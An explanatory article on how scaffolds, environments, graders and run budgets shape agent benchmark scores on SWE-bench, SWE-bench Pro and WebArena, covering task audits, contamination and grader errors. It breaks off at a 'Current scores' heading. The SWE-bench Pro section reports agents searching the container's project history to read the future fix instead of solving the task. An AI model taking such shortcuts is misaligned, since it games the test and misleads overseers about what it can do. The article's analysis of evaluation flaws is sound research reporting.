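# How Scaffolding, Tool Access and Run Budget Shape Agent Benchmark Scores: SWE-bench, WebArena and OSWorld

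## What an agent benchmark score is made of

An AI agent is a language model working in a loop. The model reads a task, outputs an action to take, such as running a command or clicking a button, receives the result, and then outputs the next action, until the work is finished or the run is stopped early. An agent benchmark is a fixed collection of these tasks with a program that checks the results. The quoted score is usually the pass rate, the share of tasks the program marks as done.

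SWE-bench, WebArena and OSWorld are among the best-known agent benchmarks. In SWE-bench, the agent fixes bugs in real open-source software. In WebArena, it carries out tasks on working copies of websites. In OSWorld, it operates a desktop computer and its applications.

The model is only one of five parts that produce a score on any of these benchmarks, and each of the other four can turn a pass into a fail. The score looks like a measurement of the model because the model's name usually appears next to it.

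The model is the trained network, which takes in text or images and produces text. It can request a tool, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains, but it cannot run the tool itself, and it retains nothing between calls. The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model that makes up for these limits. It assembles the model's input, runs the tools, returns the results and determines when to stop. The environment is what the agent acts on, such as a code repository, a website or a virtual machine, in a given starting state. The grader is the program, or sometimes a second model, that determines whether the task was done. The run budget is the set of limits on steps, time, money, reasoning effort, number of attempts and tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

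An agent is a model and a scaffold together. For example, Claude is a model made by Anthropic, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, is a scaffold. Claude running inside Claude Code is an agent.

### The trouble with "harness"

Much of the literature calls the scaffold a "harness", but the word is ambiguous. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, traces the word from armour and horse tack to software testing, where a test harness is the code that runs a program under controlled conditions. Machine learning researchers adopted that sense, so SWE-bench's "harness" is the code that runs the tests and collects the results. Agent builders then began using the word for the software that drives the model. De Macedo distinguishes the two by their loops. The evaluation code has an outer loop that goes from task to task, and the agent's software has an inner loop that carries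 out a single task.

The meaning of "harness" isn't settled. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes an "agent harness" from an "evaluation harness". Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, uses "harness" alone for the core of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Hugging Face's glossary reserves "scaffolding" for the prompts, tool descriptions and parsing rules, and "harness" for the loop that calls the model. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) also includes the file system, the sandbox and the browser in the harness, which covers most of the environment. So "we changed the harness" might mean a new prompt, a new loop, new test-running code or a new machine. Using "scaffold" for the software around the model and "grader" for whatever produces the verdict at least separates the two most different things.

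### The agent loop

Every run begins with the scaffold building an input that contains more than the task. Bolin writes that before Codex adds the user's request, it assembles general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the sandbox and its permissions, any standing instructions from the user, and the current directory and shell.

The model then replies with either a closing message or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the scaffold reads and checks the request, runs the call in the environment and appends the output to the history. The scaffold then sends the whole history back, because the model retains nothing between replies. Each such round is called a step and may include several tool calls.

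The input therefore grows with every step, but a model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once (its context window). When the history gets close to that limit, agent software usually replaces the older messages with a summary. Anthropic describes this method in the documentation for its agent software and warns that the summary may omit specific instructions from early in the session. If a model fails to follow a requirement at step 60, the requirement may have been missing from its input at that step.

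In Codex and Claude Code, a run ends when the model replies without calling a tool. Other scaffolds end the run when the model outputs an agreed phrase. With any scaffold, a run can also hit a limit, and the scaffold then ends it whatever state the work is in. The stopping rule belongs to two of the five parts, because the budget sets the limit and the scaffold enforces it.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in the notation of control theory. Let *s* be the full state of the run at some step. The scaffold applies a function *c* to turn *s* into the model's input, *c(s)*, and the model picks its next action from that input alone. It seems hard to dispute that two scaffolds with different *c* give the same model different problems to solve. How much this matters is an empirical question, though this is a position paper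 with a strong thesis about it.

### One bug, from issue to verdict

In a hypothetical example, a small Python library converts text such as "45s" into a number of seconds. A user files an issue (a bug report) saying that the library converts "1h 30m" to 3600 instead of 5400.

| Stage | What happens | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | A container, a disposable and isolated computer, holds the library as it stood before the repair. | Environment |
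| Set-up | The agent gets one attempt of at most 30 steps. | Run budget |
| First input | The model receives the issue text, a rule that each reply must contain exactly one shell command, and the phrase that ends the run. | Scaffold |
| Step 1 | The model asks for a search for the function that reads durations. The search finds it in one file. | Model chose the search; environment supplied the answer |
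| Step 2 | The model opens that file. The scaffold passes on the first 100 lines, and the model notices that the function returns as soon as it has read one unit. | Scaffold chose how much to show; model made the diagnosis |
| Step 3 | The model writes a repair but puts two commands in its reply. The scaffold runs neither and sends back an error message. | Scaffold |
| Step 4 | The model sends the edit again, correctly this time. | Model |
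| Step 5 | The model tries "1h 30m", gets 5400, and does not bother with the library's other tests. | Model |
| Step 6 | The model sends the closing phrase, and the scaffold ends the run. | Model chose the moment; scaffold set the signal |
| Verdict | A test that the agent never saw checks "1h 30m", and the library's older tests run too. All pass, and the task counts as 1. | Grader |

The imaginary scaffold here is modeled on mini-SWE-agent, a real scaffold whose central loop is about 100 lines of code. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025) reproduces that loop along with a full message log, including the one-command rule, the error messages for malformed replies and the closing phrase.

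Any one of five changes could make this run score zero. With a budget of three steps, the run ends before any edit has taken effect. (Anthropic's documentation describes a case like this, in which an agent repairs failing tests in four turns and a cap of two would have stopped it before the edit.) The scaffold might pass on ten lines of the file instead of 100, so that the faulty line never reaches the model. A package might be missing from the container, so that the model's trial run crashes for reasons unrelated to durations. The hidden test might also check "1h30m", without the space, which wasn't mentioned in the issue. Or the model might misread the function.

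Anthropic reports a hidden-test fault of this kind from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. If a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, and the tests look in one particular place, an agent that wrote a correct script can still be marked as failing.

### Only the end state counts

People call these benchmarks "end to end" because the agent has to get from the instruction to a finished result, and the grader checks that result. Anthropic distinguishes a run's transcript, which is everything the agent wrote and did, from its outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. An agent that says it has booked a flight succeeds only if the reservation is in the database.

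*AutomationBench* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks across connected applications, applies the rule strictly. An agent that updates a customer record five times when one update would do gets the same score as an agent that updates it once, though it costs more to run. The rule is a good one because it lets the agent choose its own method, requires no judgment of style, and gives no credit for a confident closing message. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) shows how the alternative can fail, using a benchmark whose grader read the agent's own report of its work. Agents lost no points for fabricated data with a well-formed report, but lost many for correct data with a contradictory report.

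All-or-nothing scoring makes failures hard to diagnose, as Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Messier*. Suppose a task has several checks, each returning 0 or 1, and passes only if every check returns 1. The task's score is then the product of the checks. With two checks, the results (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) all give zero, so the score doesn't show which check failed, let alone which part of the system was responsible.

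Long tasks make this worse because they have more steps that can fail. If a task has ten steps, each with a 95% chance of success, and the agent can't recover from a failure, it will complete the task only about 60% of the time. This estimate is too low for real agents, which do recover from errors, as when the malformed reply in step 3 wasted only one step. But it explains how a model can get nearly every step right and still have a low pass rate.

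Sometimes a score is wrong because the grader never ran. In TAU-bench, which simulates customer service, the grader runs only when the agent calls a tool that closes the episode or the simulated customer sends a stop signal. On one public leaderboard, a general-purpose scaffold looked clearly worse than a rival, but many of its runs had ended in neither way and so had never been graded. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reports that when the scores were recomputed by running the recorded actions through the benchmark's reward function, the scaffold's accuracy on the 41 tasks in question rose from 0.30 to 0.43, while the rival's barely changed.

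A pass can also be due to the scaffold rather than the model. *The Double Measurement Confound* describes a scaffold that used fixed rules to retry failed requests, remove duplicate rows, fetch every page of results and submit the answer. Two leading models each scored 97.5 with this scaffold, while a set of hand-written rules with no language model scored 96.8.

Far fewer things can affect the score on a question-and-answer test than on an agent benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, gives the example of GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. The model gets a question, four options and an instruction, and replies once. A text search then extracts the chosen letter from the reply. There is no environment that could break and no history to summarise. Even so, the four software libraries that Epoch AI compared word the instruction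 in four different ways. Its own trials of one model with varied prompts and settings gave averages from 74% to 80%, a spread that can't be distinguished from chance on such a small test. Saying "the model scored 77%" is loose but fair for this kind of test, but for an agent benchmark it leaves out most of the system that produced the score.

### Five inputs and one name

Written out, the score is a function of all five parts:

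score(M, S, E, G, B) = (1/*n*) × the sum of G(final state of task *i*), for *i* from 1 to *n*

An agent benchmark score depends on five parts: the model, the scaffold, the environment, the run budget and the grader. On each task, the scaffold runs the model in the environment within the budget, and the grader marks the final state as 0 or 1. Model output varies between runs, so repeating the benchmark with the same five parts will usually give a somewhat different score.

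The boundaries between these parts are partly a matter of convention. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) lists nearly the same five, with a stopping rule in place of the budget. Zhang and colleagues use only two, model and scaffold. M can also vary when the model is nominally the same. Epoch AI found that the same openly available model scored differently depending on which company's servers it ran on, in some cases because the service cut replies short.

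Published tables usually list M and little else. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, observe that public leaderboards rank coding agents mainly by model, as though the scaffold were constant. Moghadasi and Ghaderi began their audit after finding two reports that gave nominally the same model scores about ten points apart on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task selection from SWE-bench. The reports used different scaffolds, and an afternoon spent with both reports and the benchmark's code did not settle which score to cite. In the audit, none of the eight agent benchmark papers specified its environment exactly enough for a reader to be sure of rebuilding it. This is a rough check, because a single auditor scored the papers in one pass, but one or two scoring errors would still leave most of the papers short of that standard.

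Some benchmark papers describe what they tested more carefully. *SciExam for ENSO* (2026), in which agents build climate models, states that it compares complete systems rather than language models alone, and gives the six-hour time budget and the reasoning settings.

Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, argues that a system's score supports a claim about the model alone only if the comparison is designed for this, for example by testing each model in several scaffolds and each scaffold with several models. Otherwise, the score describes only the configuration that produced it. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) notes that public leaderboards tend to be sparse and unbalanced, with different models in different scaffolds and many combinations missing.

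## SWE-bench: repairing real software

Every SWE-bench task comes from a repair that programmers have already made. Open-source projects on GitHub, a site for storing and discussing code, keep a public record of their bug fixes. A user opens an issue, someone writes a fix and submits it as a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge it if they approve. The record contains a description of the problem, the code from just before the fix, the fix and often new tests. In SWE-bench, the agent gets the description and the old code, and the grader uses the tests to check the agent's fix.

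### From pull request to task

To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They selected merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the new tests for each one before and after applying the fix, and kept it only if at least one test went from failing to passing and the project installed and ran without errors. This left 2,294 tasks, or about one in forty of the original pull requests.

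The agent submits a patch, a file listing the lines to change, and the grader runs two groups of tests on the patched code. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the fix is in, so they check the repair. The agent never sees them. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix, so they check that the agent hasn't broken anything else. In the notation of the previous section, G is 1 if the patch applies and every test in both groups passes, and 0 otherwise. The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests, but in 60% of tasks only one fail-to-pass test checks the repair.

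OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) shows the issue and the hidden test for a task from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. SymPy's `kernS` function turns text into a mathematical expression. A user reported that it crashed on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)" because the code used a variable before giving it a value. The agent gets that report and SymPy's code from before the repair. The one relevant line of the hidden test checks that `kernS` turns the same text into the right expression, so the old code fails it. Any repair that produces the right expression and keeps SymPy's other tests passing scores 1.

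The tests can also catch a faulty repair that looks right. In a task from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation, an early model found the correct function but rewrote it as though a setting were always on. The patch failed a test that switched the setting off.

Much of the work is finding the code to change. The average issue is 195 words long, the average project has 438,000 lines of code, and the average fix changes about 33 lines. Jimenez and colleagues first tested models without agents. A keyword search picked some files, and the model had to write the patch in one reply without running anything. Claude 2, the best model they tried, resolved 1.96% of the tasks, and fewer than half of its patches could be applied to the code. When they gave it the files that the real fix had edited, it resolved 4.8%.

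### Screening by hand

A test written for one particular fix may be unfair to anyone who has read only the issue. In a task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a user pointed out that a function ignored its `copy` option and asked whether that was intended. In the pull request discussion, the developers decided to keep the option for now and warn people who used it. The hidden test checks for that warning in the exact wording they chose, so an agent that made the option work instead would fail.

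To remove such tasks, OpenAI and the benchmark's creators had 93 Python developers review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was, and again on how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI discarded any task that any developer rated 2 or 3 on either scale, along with any that had another major fault. The reviewers flagged the issue text in 38.3% of tasks and the tests in 61.1%. In total, OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks, which left about 540. To make the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, it took as many of the long tasks as it could from these and chose the rest at random. In the sample ratings that OpenAI published, the `kernS` task got a 0 on both scales.

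GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, scored 16% on the original set and 33.2% on Verified. Scores also rose within each band of difficulty, as expected if the reviewers had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones. However, most tasks in Verified are short. The developers estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of the 500 tasks and more than an hour for only 45.

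A published Verified score doesn't always cover all 500 tasks. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of them for o3 and o4-mini because it had trouble getting the other environments to work. Epoch AI leaves 16 tasks out of its own runs, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

### The February 2026 audit of Verified

By early 2026 progress on Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the tasks were to blame. OpenAI ran o3 on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 tasks it did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. The reviewers judged 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) to be so flawed that even the most capable person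 or model would find them extremely difficult or impossible.

In 49 of the 82, the tests require implementation details that aren't in the issue. In one example from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the original programmer wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. If a working solution has no function with that name, the test file crashes before running any checks.

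In another 26 tasks, the tests cover more than the description does. For example, a SymPy pull request fixed three separate issues in one function, but the task describes only one of them. Models often fixed the described issue but failed on the other two. The remaining seven tasks had assorted faults.

The 59.4% covers only the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited, not the other 362. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model, o3, kept failing, and bad tasks were bound to be concentrated there because tests that reject correct work cause such failures. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of all 500, which is better read as a minimum. Tests weak enough to accept a wrong repair would rarely show up among a model's failures, and o3 may have passed many tasks with such tests.

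Even the minimum is higher than Epoch AI's earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of tasks were flawed. Epoch AI had reasoned that maintainers had approved every fix and that three reviewers had screened every task. The first reason looks weak in hindsight, because a maintainer who merges a pull request is approving the code and has no reason to check whether someone else could pass its tests from the issue alone.

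### Contamination

The audit's other finding concerned contamination, which means that a benchmark's tasks or solutions were in the model's training data or are within the agent's reach during a run. SWE-bench is badly exposed to it because the issues, fixes and tests are all on the public web, in projects that many model developers train on. Jimenez and colleagues looked for early signs of it by comparing scores on tasks from before and after 2023, and found little difference for most models. But the scores were below 5%, so memorised answers could not have inflated them much.

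OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't specify. The model wrote in its reasoning that the parameter had perhaps been added around Django 4.1, and that the hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about the tasks. GPT-5 had each task's description, fix and tests, and 15 turns to vary its prompts and draw out details. One judge model graded how much the target model revealed, and another checked in the strongest cases that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer to the target model. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks.

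The published examples differ in how strongly they suggest that a model had seen the fix in training, and Gemini's is the strongest. The task concerned a bug that let Django usernames end in a stray line break because of one symbol in a search pattern. Given only the task's identifier, Gemini returned the substance of the issue and the complete fix, down to the line numbers. GPT-5.2 had a hint from the issue's title, which partly gives away the fix, but its answer also included a condition on passwords that the title doesn't mention. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word, but the comment was in the old code that the fix deleted, so the model could have learned it from the project's source without seeing the fix.

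None of this measures how many points of a score come from memory. OpenAI states that models were more likely to pass tasks they had seen, but doesn't say how much more likely. Newer results give a rough idea of how large the effect could be. Claude Opus 5 scores 97.0% on the *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard run by Vals AI, an independent testing company. That is 15 failures in 500 tasks, so the model must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers considered close to impossible. The same score could result if the model had seen the solutions, if it is good at guessing what a project's developers would have done, or if the engineers judged the tasks too harshly.

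OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro in its place.

### SWE-bench Pro

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) presents a harder benchmark, built at Scale AI, a data and evaluation company. Its 1,865 tasks come from 41 projects and are divided into three sets. Anyone can download the 731 public tasks. Another 858 stay private so that Scale can later check whether developers have tuned their models to the public ones. The last 276 come from the private code of 18 startups, and Scale publishes scores on them but not the code.

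The tasks in SWE-bench Pro are much bigger than those in Verified, where 161 of the 500 need a change of only one or two lines. Deng and colleagues excluded trivial edits from Pro, and its average reference fix changes 107 lines across about four files. Besides Python, the tasks also cover JavaScript, TypeScript and Go.

To limit contamination, the two open-source parts use only projects with strong copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues reasoned that these licences would deter companies from training on the code, but it is still on the public web. OpenAI found some contamination when it ran its questioning procedure on Pro, though the cases were rarer and milder, and no model produced a complete fix word for word.

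SWE-bench Pro addresses unfair tests by giving the agent more information. People rewrote each problem statement and added a list of requirements drawn from the tests, plus the names of any new functions or classes the tests rely on. For example, in a task that adds Google Books as a data source for the Open Library website, the requirements specify a function named `stage_from_google_books`. A similar line would have made the pylint task fair. When Deng and colleagues removed these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%, which they attribute to tests rejecting valid alternatives. Pro therefore mostly tests whether an agent can carry out a detailed specification. It deliberately leaves out the separate skill of interpreting vague bug reports.

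### The audit of Pro

OpenAI's endorsement lasted about five months. In July 2026 it published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious based on their instructions, their tests and the models' attempts. Two reviews of those 286 then ran in parallel. In one, agents built on Codex investigated each task several times with access to its code, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five software engineers examined each task. The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public split), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that roughly 30% of the public tasks were broken.

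This figure is a share of the whole public split, so it is comparable to 16.4% for Verified, not the 59.4% from February. On that basis, OpenAI found a larger share of broken tasks in the benchmark it had recommended as Verified's replacement. The comparison is loose because the two audits selected suspect tasks differently, and this one also counted tests that are too lenient.

Many of the faults are familiar ones, namely tests that are too strict and prompts that omit something the tests enforce. Some prompts are misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes an Open Library task whose description called for one space where the hidden test expected two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail. Tests that are too lenient raise scores instead, by letting incomplete work pass. The engineers considered this the main fault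 in 9.4% of the public tasks; the figure from the agent-assisted review was 4.1%. Because the faults can either lower or raise a Pro score, there is no simple way to correct it.

Pro also leaked answers to agents. Morph, a company that sells access to coding models, describes a March 2026 bug report that the task containers included each project's full history, including the future fix. An agent could search the history for the right function name and read the answer. The person who filed the report ran 100 tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 in mini-SWE-agent, the minimal scaffold from the previous section, and found that the agent had done this in 21% of them. Because this contamination happens during the run, careful handling of training data would not prevent it. The Decoder reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its coding index in June for this reason.

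The most quoted fact about Pro is that the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The 23.3% belongs to GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, which Deng and colleagues stopped after 50 turns or two dollars per task. At high effort under the same limits, it scored 25.9%. On the current leaderboard, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5 at high effort scores 41.8%, with up to 250 turns and no cost limit. So a good part of the rise was possible without a new model. The 80.3% is Anthropic's own result for Claude Mythos 5, according to a table in R&D World (2026). Some outdated tests, including ones that passed only in the year 2025, were also removed in between, according to the update notes for Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* code. Models certainly improved over those months, but the 57-point rise doesn't measure by how much, because the run limits and tests changed too.

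OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and named no replacement. It called for experienced developers to write new benchmark problems specifically for testing, arguing that pull requests record collaborative work and were never meant to be self-contained test problems.

Scale seems to have responded by repairing the benchmark. Morph reports that on September 22 Scale released SWE-Bench Pro V2, a validated public split of 642 tasks. That is only 89 fewer than before, while OpenAI's reviewers considered 200 or 249 tasks broken, so Scale presumably either fixed many of the disputed tasks or disagreed about them. The original SWE-bench team has moved on to other work. The news list on the SWE-bench site does not mention the February audit, and its May 2026 entry announces ProgramBench, in which models write whole programs from scratch.

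### The newest scores

| Tasks | Model | Score | Who ran it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified (500) | Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | Vals AI; mini-SWE-agent with a command line as the only tool |
| Pro, public (731) | Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% ± 3.1 | Scale Labs; mini-SWE-agent, up to 250 turns, no cost limit |
| Pro, commercial (276) | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51.5% ± 5.5 | Scale Labs, as Morph reports; mini-SWE-agent |
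| Pro, part unstated | Claude Fable 5.1 | 81.2% | Anthropic; maximum effort, mean of five trials, scaffold unstated |
| Pro, part unstated | Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.9% | Anthropic, as Morph reports; setup unstated |

The details for Claude Fable 5.1 come from LLM Reference, a site that catalogues model scores. In the Pro rows, Anthropic's models score 20 or 30 points higher than Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, but these scores aren't directly comparable, because Scale Labs hasn't run any of Anthropic's recent models and developers generally test their own models in scaffolds they choose.

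The 89.9% is odd in the same way as the 97.0% on Verified. If Anthropic used the public split, Claude Opus 5.5 failed about 74 tasks. OpenAI's more cautious review counted about 170 broken tasks on which correct solutions should often fail, excluding those with lenient tests. The model would therefore have passed more than half of these broken tasks.

Private code is the best available check on contamination, and models score lower on it. Muse Spark 1.1 scores ten points lower on the commercial part of SWE-bench Pro, which uses startups' private code, than on the public part. Claude Opus 4.5 falls from 45.9% to 23.4%, according to Morph's account of Scale's leaderboards. Memorised public code could explain these gaps, but the startups' projects may also be harder to work on.

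### Reading a nearly saturated test

Vals AI has archived its Verified leaderboard and no longer adds new models because too many score near the top. Seven models score between 95.0% and 97.0%, and only four tasks separate Claude Opus 5 from GPT-5.6 Sol, which is in third place. For a score of 97% on 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.97 × 0.03 / 500), or about 0.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of roughly ±1.5 points. The order at the top therefore means very little, even if all the remaining tasks are fair.

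Large score gaps are still informative, particularly on this leaderboard, where nearly every model ran in the same scaffold. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.4% and GPT-5 scored 69.0%, both too far below Claude Opus 5 for flawed tests to explain the difference. Longer tasks continued to separate models after the short ones had stopped doing so. On the 42 tasks that reviewers expected to take between one and four hours, GPT-5 passed 26%, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 74% and Claude Opus 5 passed 90%. DeepSeek V4 Pro has since passed all 42, so these tasks can no longer show improvement at the top either.

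Claude Opus 5 cost $1.29 per task, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.10 and passed three fewer tasks out of 500. This is probably the most useful comparison left in the table for someone choosing a model for small, well-described Python repairs.

Agents are likely to score well below 97% on a company's own code, even if every patch that passes the tests counts as a success, whether or not a maintainer would accept it. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested eight combinations of model and scaffold on private production code licensed from companies, with tasks such as billing, tax calculation and moving customers between systems. The best combination, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, resolved 38.8%. The benchmark has only ten tasks, so a different ten could easily change the exact figure, but chance in the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 60 points.

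## WebArena: tasks on copies of websites

SWE-bench reuses tests that programmers had already written. No such tests exist for everyday tasks on websites, such as answering "When was the last time I bought shampoo?", so WebArena uses tasks, graders and websites made for the benchmark.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) chose the kinds of site in *WebArena* by reviewing about 200 samples of their own browsing history. They set up working copies of a shop, a store's admin pages, a Reddit-style forum, GitLab (a site for hosting and discussing code) and a map, plus an offline Wikipedia. The sites run on open-source software and hold mostly real data, including about 90,000 products, 127,390 forum posts and 300 code repositories. The agent starts logged in as a particular user. On the shop site, this user is a customer with more than 35 orders over two years, so questions about past purchases have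 answers.

Using copies of websites makes it fairer to compare agents tested at different times. On live sites, prices and posts change, and CAPTCHAs block automated visitors, so two agents tested a month apart would face different tasks. Each WebArena site runs in its own container, which testers can replace with a fresh one in a minute or less. Agents can also place orders and delete reviews without affecting anyone.

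The copies are more reliable than the real web, though. *WAREX* reports that success rates dropped significantly when network faults and other real-world problems were added to WebArena and two similar benchmarks. Copies can also be unavailable. *Web$hell* (2026) evaluates only 789 of the 812 tasks in a later version of WebArena because its team couldn't download the Wikipedia copy that the other 23 need.

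### Five tasks and their graders

Zhou and colleagues wrote 241 templates (task descriptions with blanks) and filled them in to make 812 tasks. One template is "create a {site1} account identical to my {site2} one". Some tasks require the agent to answer a question, some to find a page, and others to change something on a site. According to their July 2023 preprint, the shop, the admin pages and GitLab each account for 22% to 23% of the tasks, and the map and the forum for about 13% each. The remaining 5.9% involve several sites.

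The grader's method depends on the task:

| Task | What the grader checks |
|---|---|
| Name the customer with the most cancellations | The answer is identical to "Samantha Jones" |
| Find the customer with a given phone number | The answer contains "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com" |
| Compare walking and driving times between two places | GPT-4 judges whether the answer means 2h58min on foot and 21min by car |
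| Open the merge requests assigned to the user | The final page has the right address |
| Ask on the forum whether one needs a car in New York | A program finds the newest post and checks that its address contains "/f/nyc" and its text contains "a car in NYC" |

An agent that answers the cancellations task with "The customer is Samantha Jones." would score 0, because its answer is correct but not identical to the stored text. Checking only that the answer contains the right words would fix this, but that rule can be too lenient, since an agent that pasted in the whole customer list would pass the phone-number task. The rule can also be too strict. For example, a forum post that reads "Is a car necessary in NYC?" would fail.

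The GPT-4 judge was meant for answers that can take many forms. Zhou and colleagues compared 40 of its verdicts with their own and disagreed with one. Most of the judgments are simple, because 49 of the 82 tasks that use the judge have a date or a length of time as the answer.

### Impossible tasks

Some tasks are deliberately impossible, to test whether the agent makes something up. In one, the agent has to find the shop's phone number, which isn't on the site. The right answer to these tasks is "N/A". The published percentages imply that there are 36 of them, so an agent that replied "N/A" to everything without opening a page would score about 4%, compared with 5.05% for Google's text-bison-001, the weakest model in the original experiments.

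The impossible tasks made the first results very sensitive to the prompt. Zhou and colleagues initially told the models to answer "N/A" if they believed a task was impossible. GPT-4 then gave up on 54.9% of the possible tasks and passed 95 tasks overall (11.70%), including 28 impossible ones. When the researchers deleted that one sentence, it passed 117 (14.41%), including 16 impossible ones.

The best result in the 2023 paper was 14.41%, with a limit of 30 steps. Five computer science students attempted one task from each of 170 templates and completed 78.24% of them, taking an average of 110 seconds per task. Half of their failures came from misreading the task, such as giving a distance when it asked for a time, or from leaving it incomplete. A higher score than theirs is therefore possible. With only 170 tasks, the human score also has a margin of error of about six points either way.

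### How often the grader is wrong

*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) checked the original grader against human judgment on a selection of 165 WebArena tasks. The researchers ran GPT-5.5 in four setups and reviewed every run that the grader had marked as failed, using screenshots and records of the site's state. In each setup, they found that 9 to 14 of these runs had completed the task, equal to 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points of the score. Correcting these grades raised the best setup's score from 30.9% to 38.2%.

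The usual causes were answers in the wrong format, changes to a site that the grader missed, and trouble with the closing action. In one run, the agent found a driving time of about three hours and 24 minutes by its fourth step. It then sent several malformed closing actions, and the run counted as an error even though the agent eventually exited correctly.

Gan and colleagues didn't review the runs graded as passes, so their corrections could only raise the score. If the grader also passed some runs that should have failed, the net error could be smaller than these figures suggest.

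### WebArena Verified

ServiceNow, a business software company, maintains a repaired version of the benchmark. The workshop paper *WebArena Verified* describes an audit of all 812 tasks. The auditors kept the websites but reworded ambiguous instructions and corrected graders that didn't match their tasks. When a task involves changing something on a site, the new graders check the site's underlying data for the change.

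The biggest change is in how agents report their answers. According to ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, an agent must now reply in a fixed format with separate fields for the kind of work it did (retrieving data, changing something or navigating), the outcome, and any data it retrieved. The grader has an expected data type for each field and converts different ways of writing the same value into one form.

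In Task 108, the agent must report the number of successful orders in each month from January to May 2023. In ServiceNow's example, the agent answers Jan 12, Feb 7, March 5, April 9 and May 5. The stored answer has "january" and "february", so a plain text comparison would reject the agent's answer at the first entry. The new grader treats the field as a month and the counts as numbers, converts "Jan" to "january", and then compares the two lists. They match, so the score is 1, but it would be 0 if the agent had answered 13 for January.

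This method needs no model as a judge. To make it workable, ServiceNow added the expected answer format to many task descriptions, as its paper *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation* explains. SWE-bench Pro similarly tells the agent what the grader will look for. This seems fairer in WebArena, which was never meant to test how agents format answers.

To check navigation and changes to a site, the new grader reads a network trace, a log of every request the browser sent and the response it got. The original grader looked for particular elements on the page, so a redesign could break it. A trace doesn't depend on the layout, and researchers can use it to regrade old runs without starting the websites.

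The new format also catches some false passes. ServiceNow reports that the original grader could pass an agent that opened the right page but never read the data the task asked for, because the grader checked only the page. The new format requires the agent to report that it retrieved data and to supply that data, so the same run fails. For impossible tasks, the agent must now choose a specific reason, such as "not found" or "permission denied", where "N/A" used to be enough. However, an agent can now do the work and still fail because it labeled the work incorrectly.

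The repairs reduced false negatives (successful runs marked as failures) by about 11% for the one baseline agent in the workshop paper. That figure can't be used to correct other agents' scores, because the number of false negatives depends on how each agent words its answers.

ServiceNow also offers WebArena Verified Hard, a selection of difficult tasks that costs less to run. The workshop paper describes a version with 137 tasks, but the current one has 258, so a score needs a version number. According to ServiceNow's *Hard Subset*, the team estimated each task's difficulty from the runs of eight agents and then took at most three tasks from each category. It left out tasks that use only the map because it had found contamination in them.

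### Current scores

The first six rows below come from Steel.dev's public tracker of scores on the original WebArena, and the last comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*.

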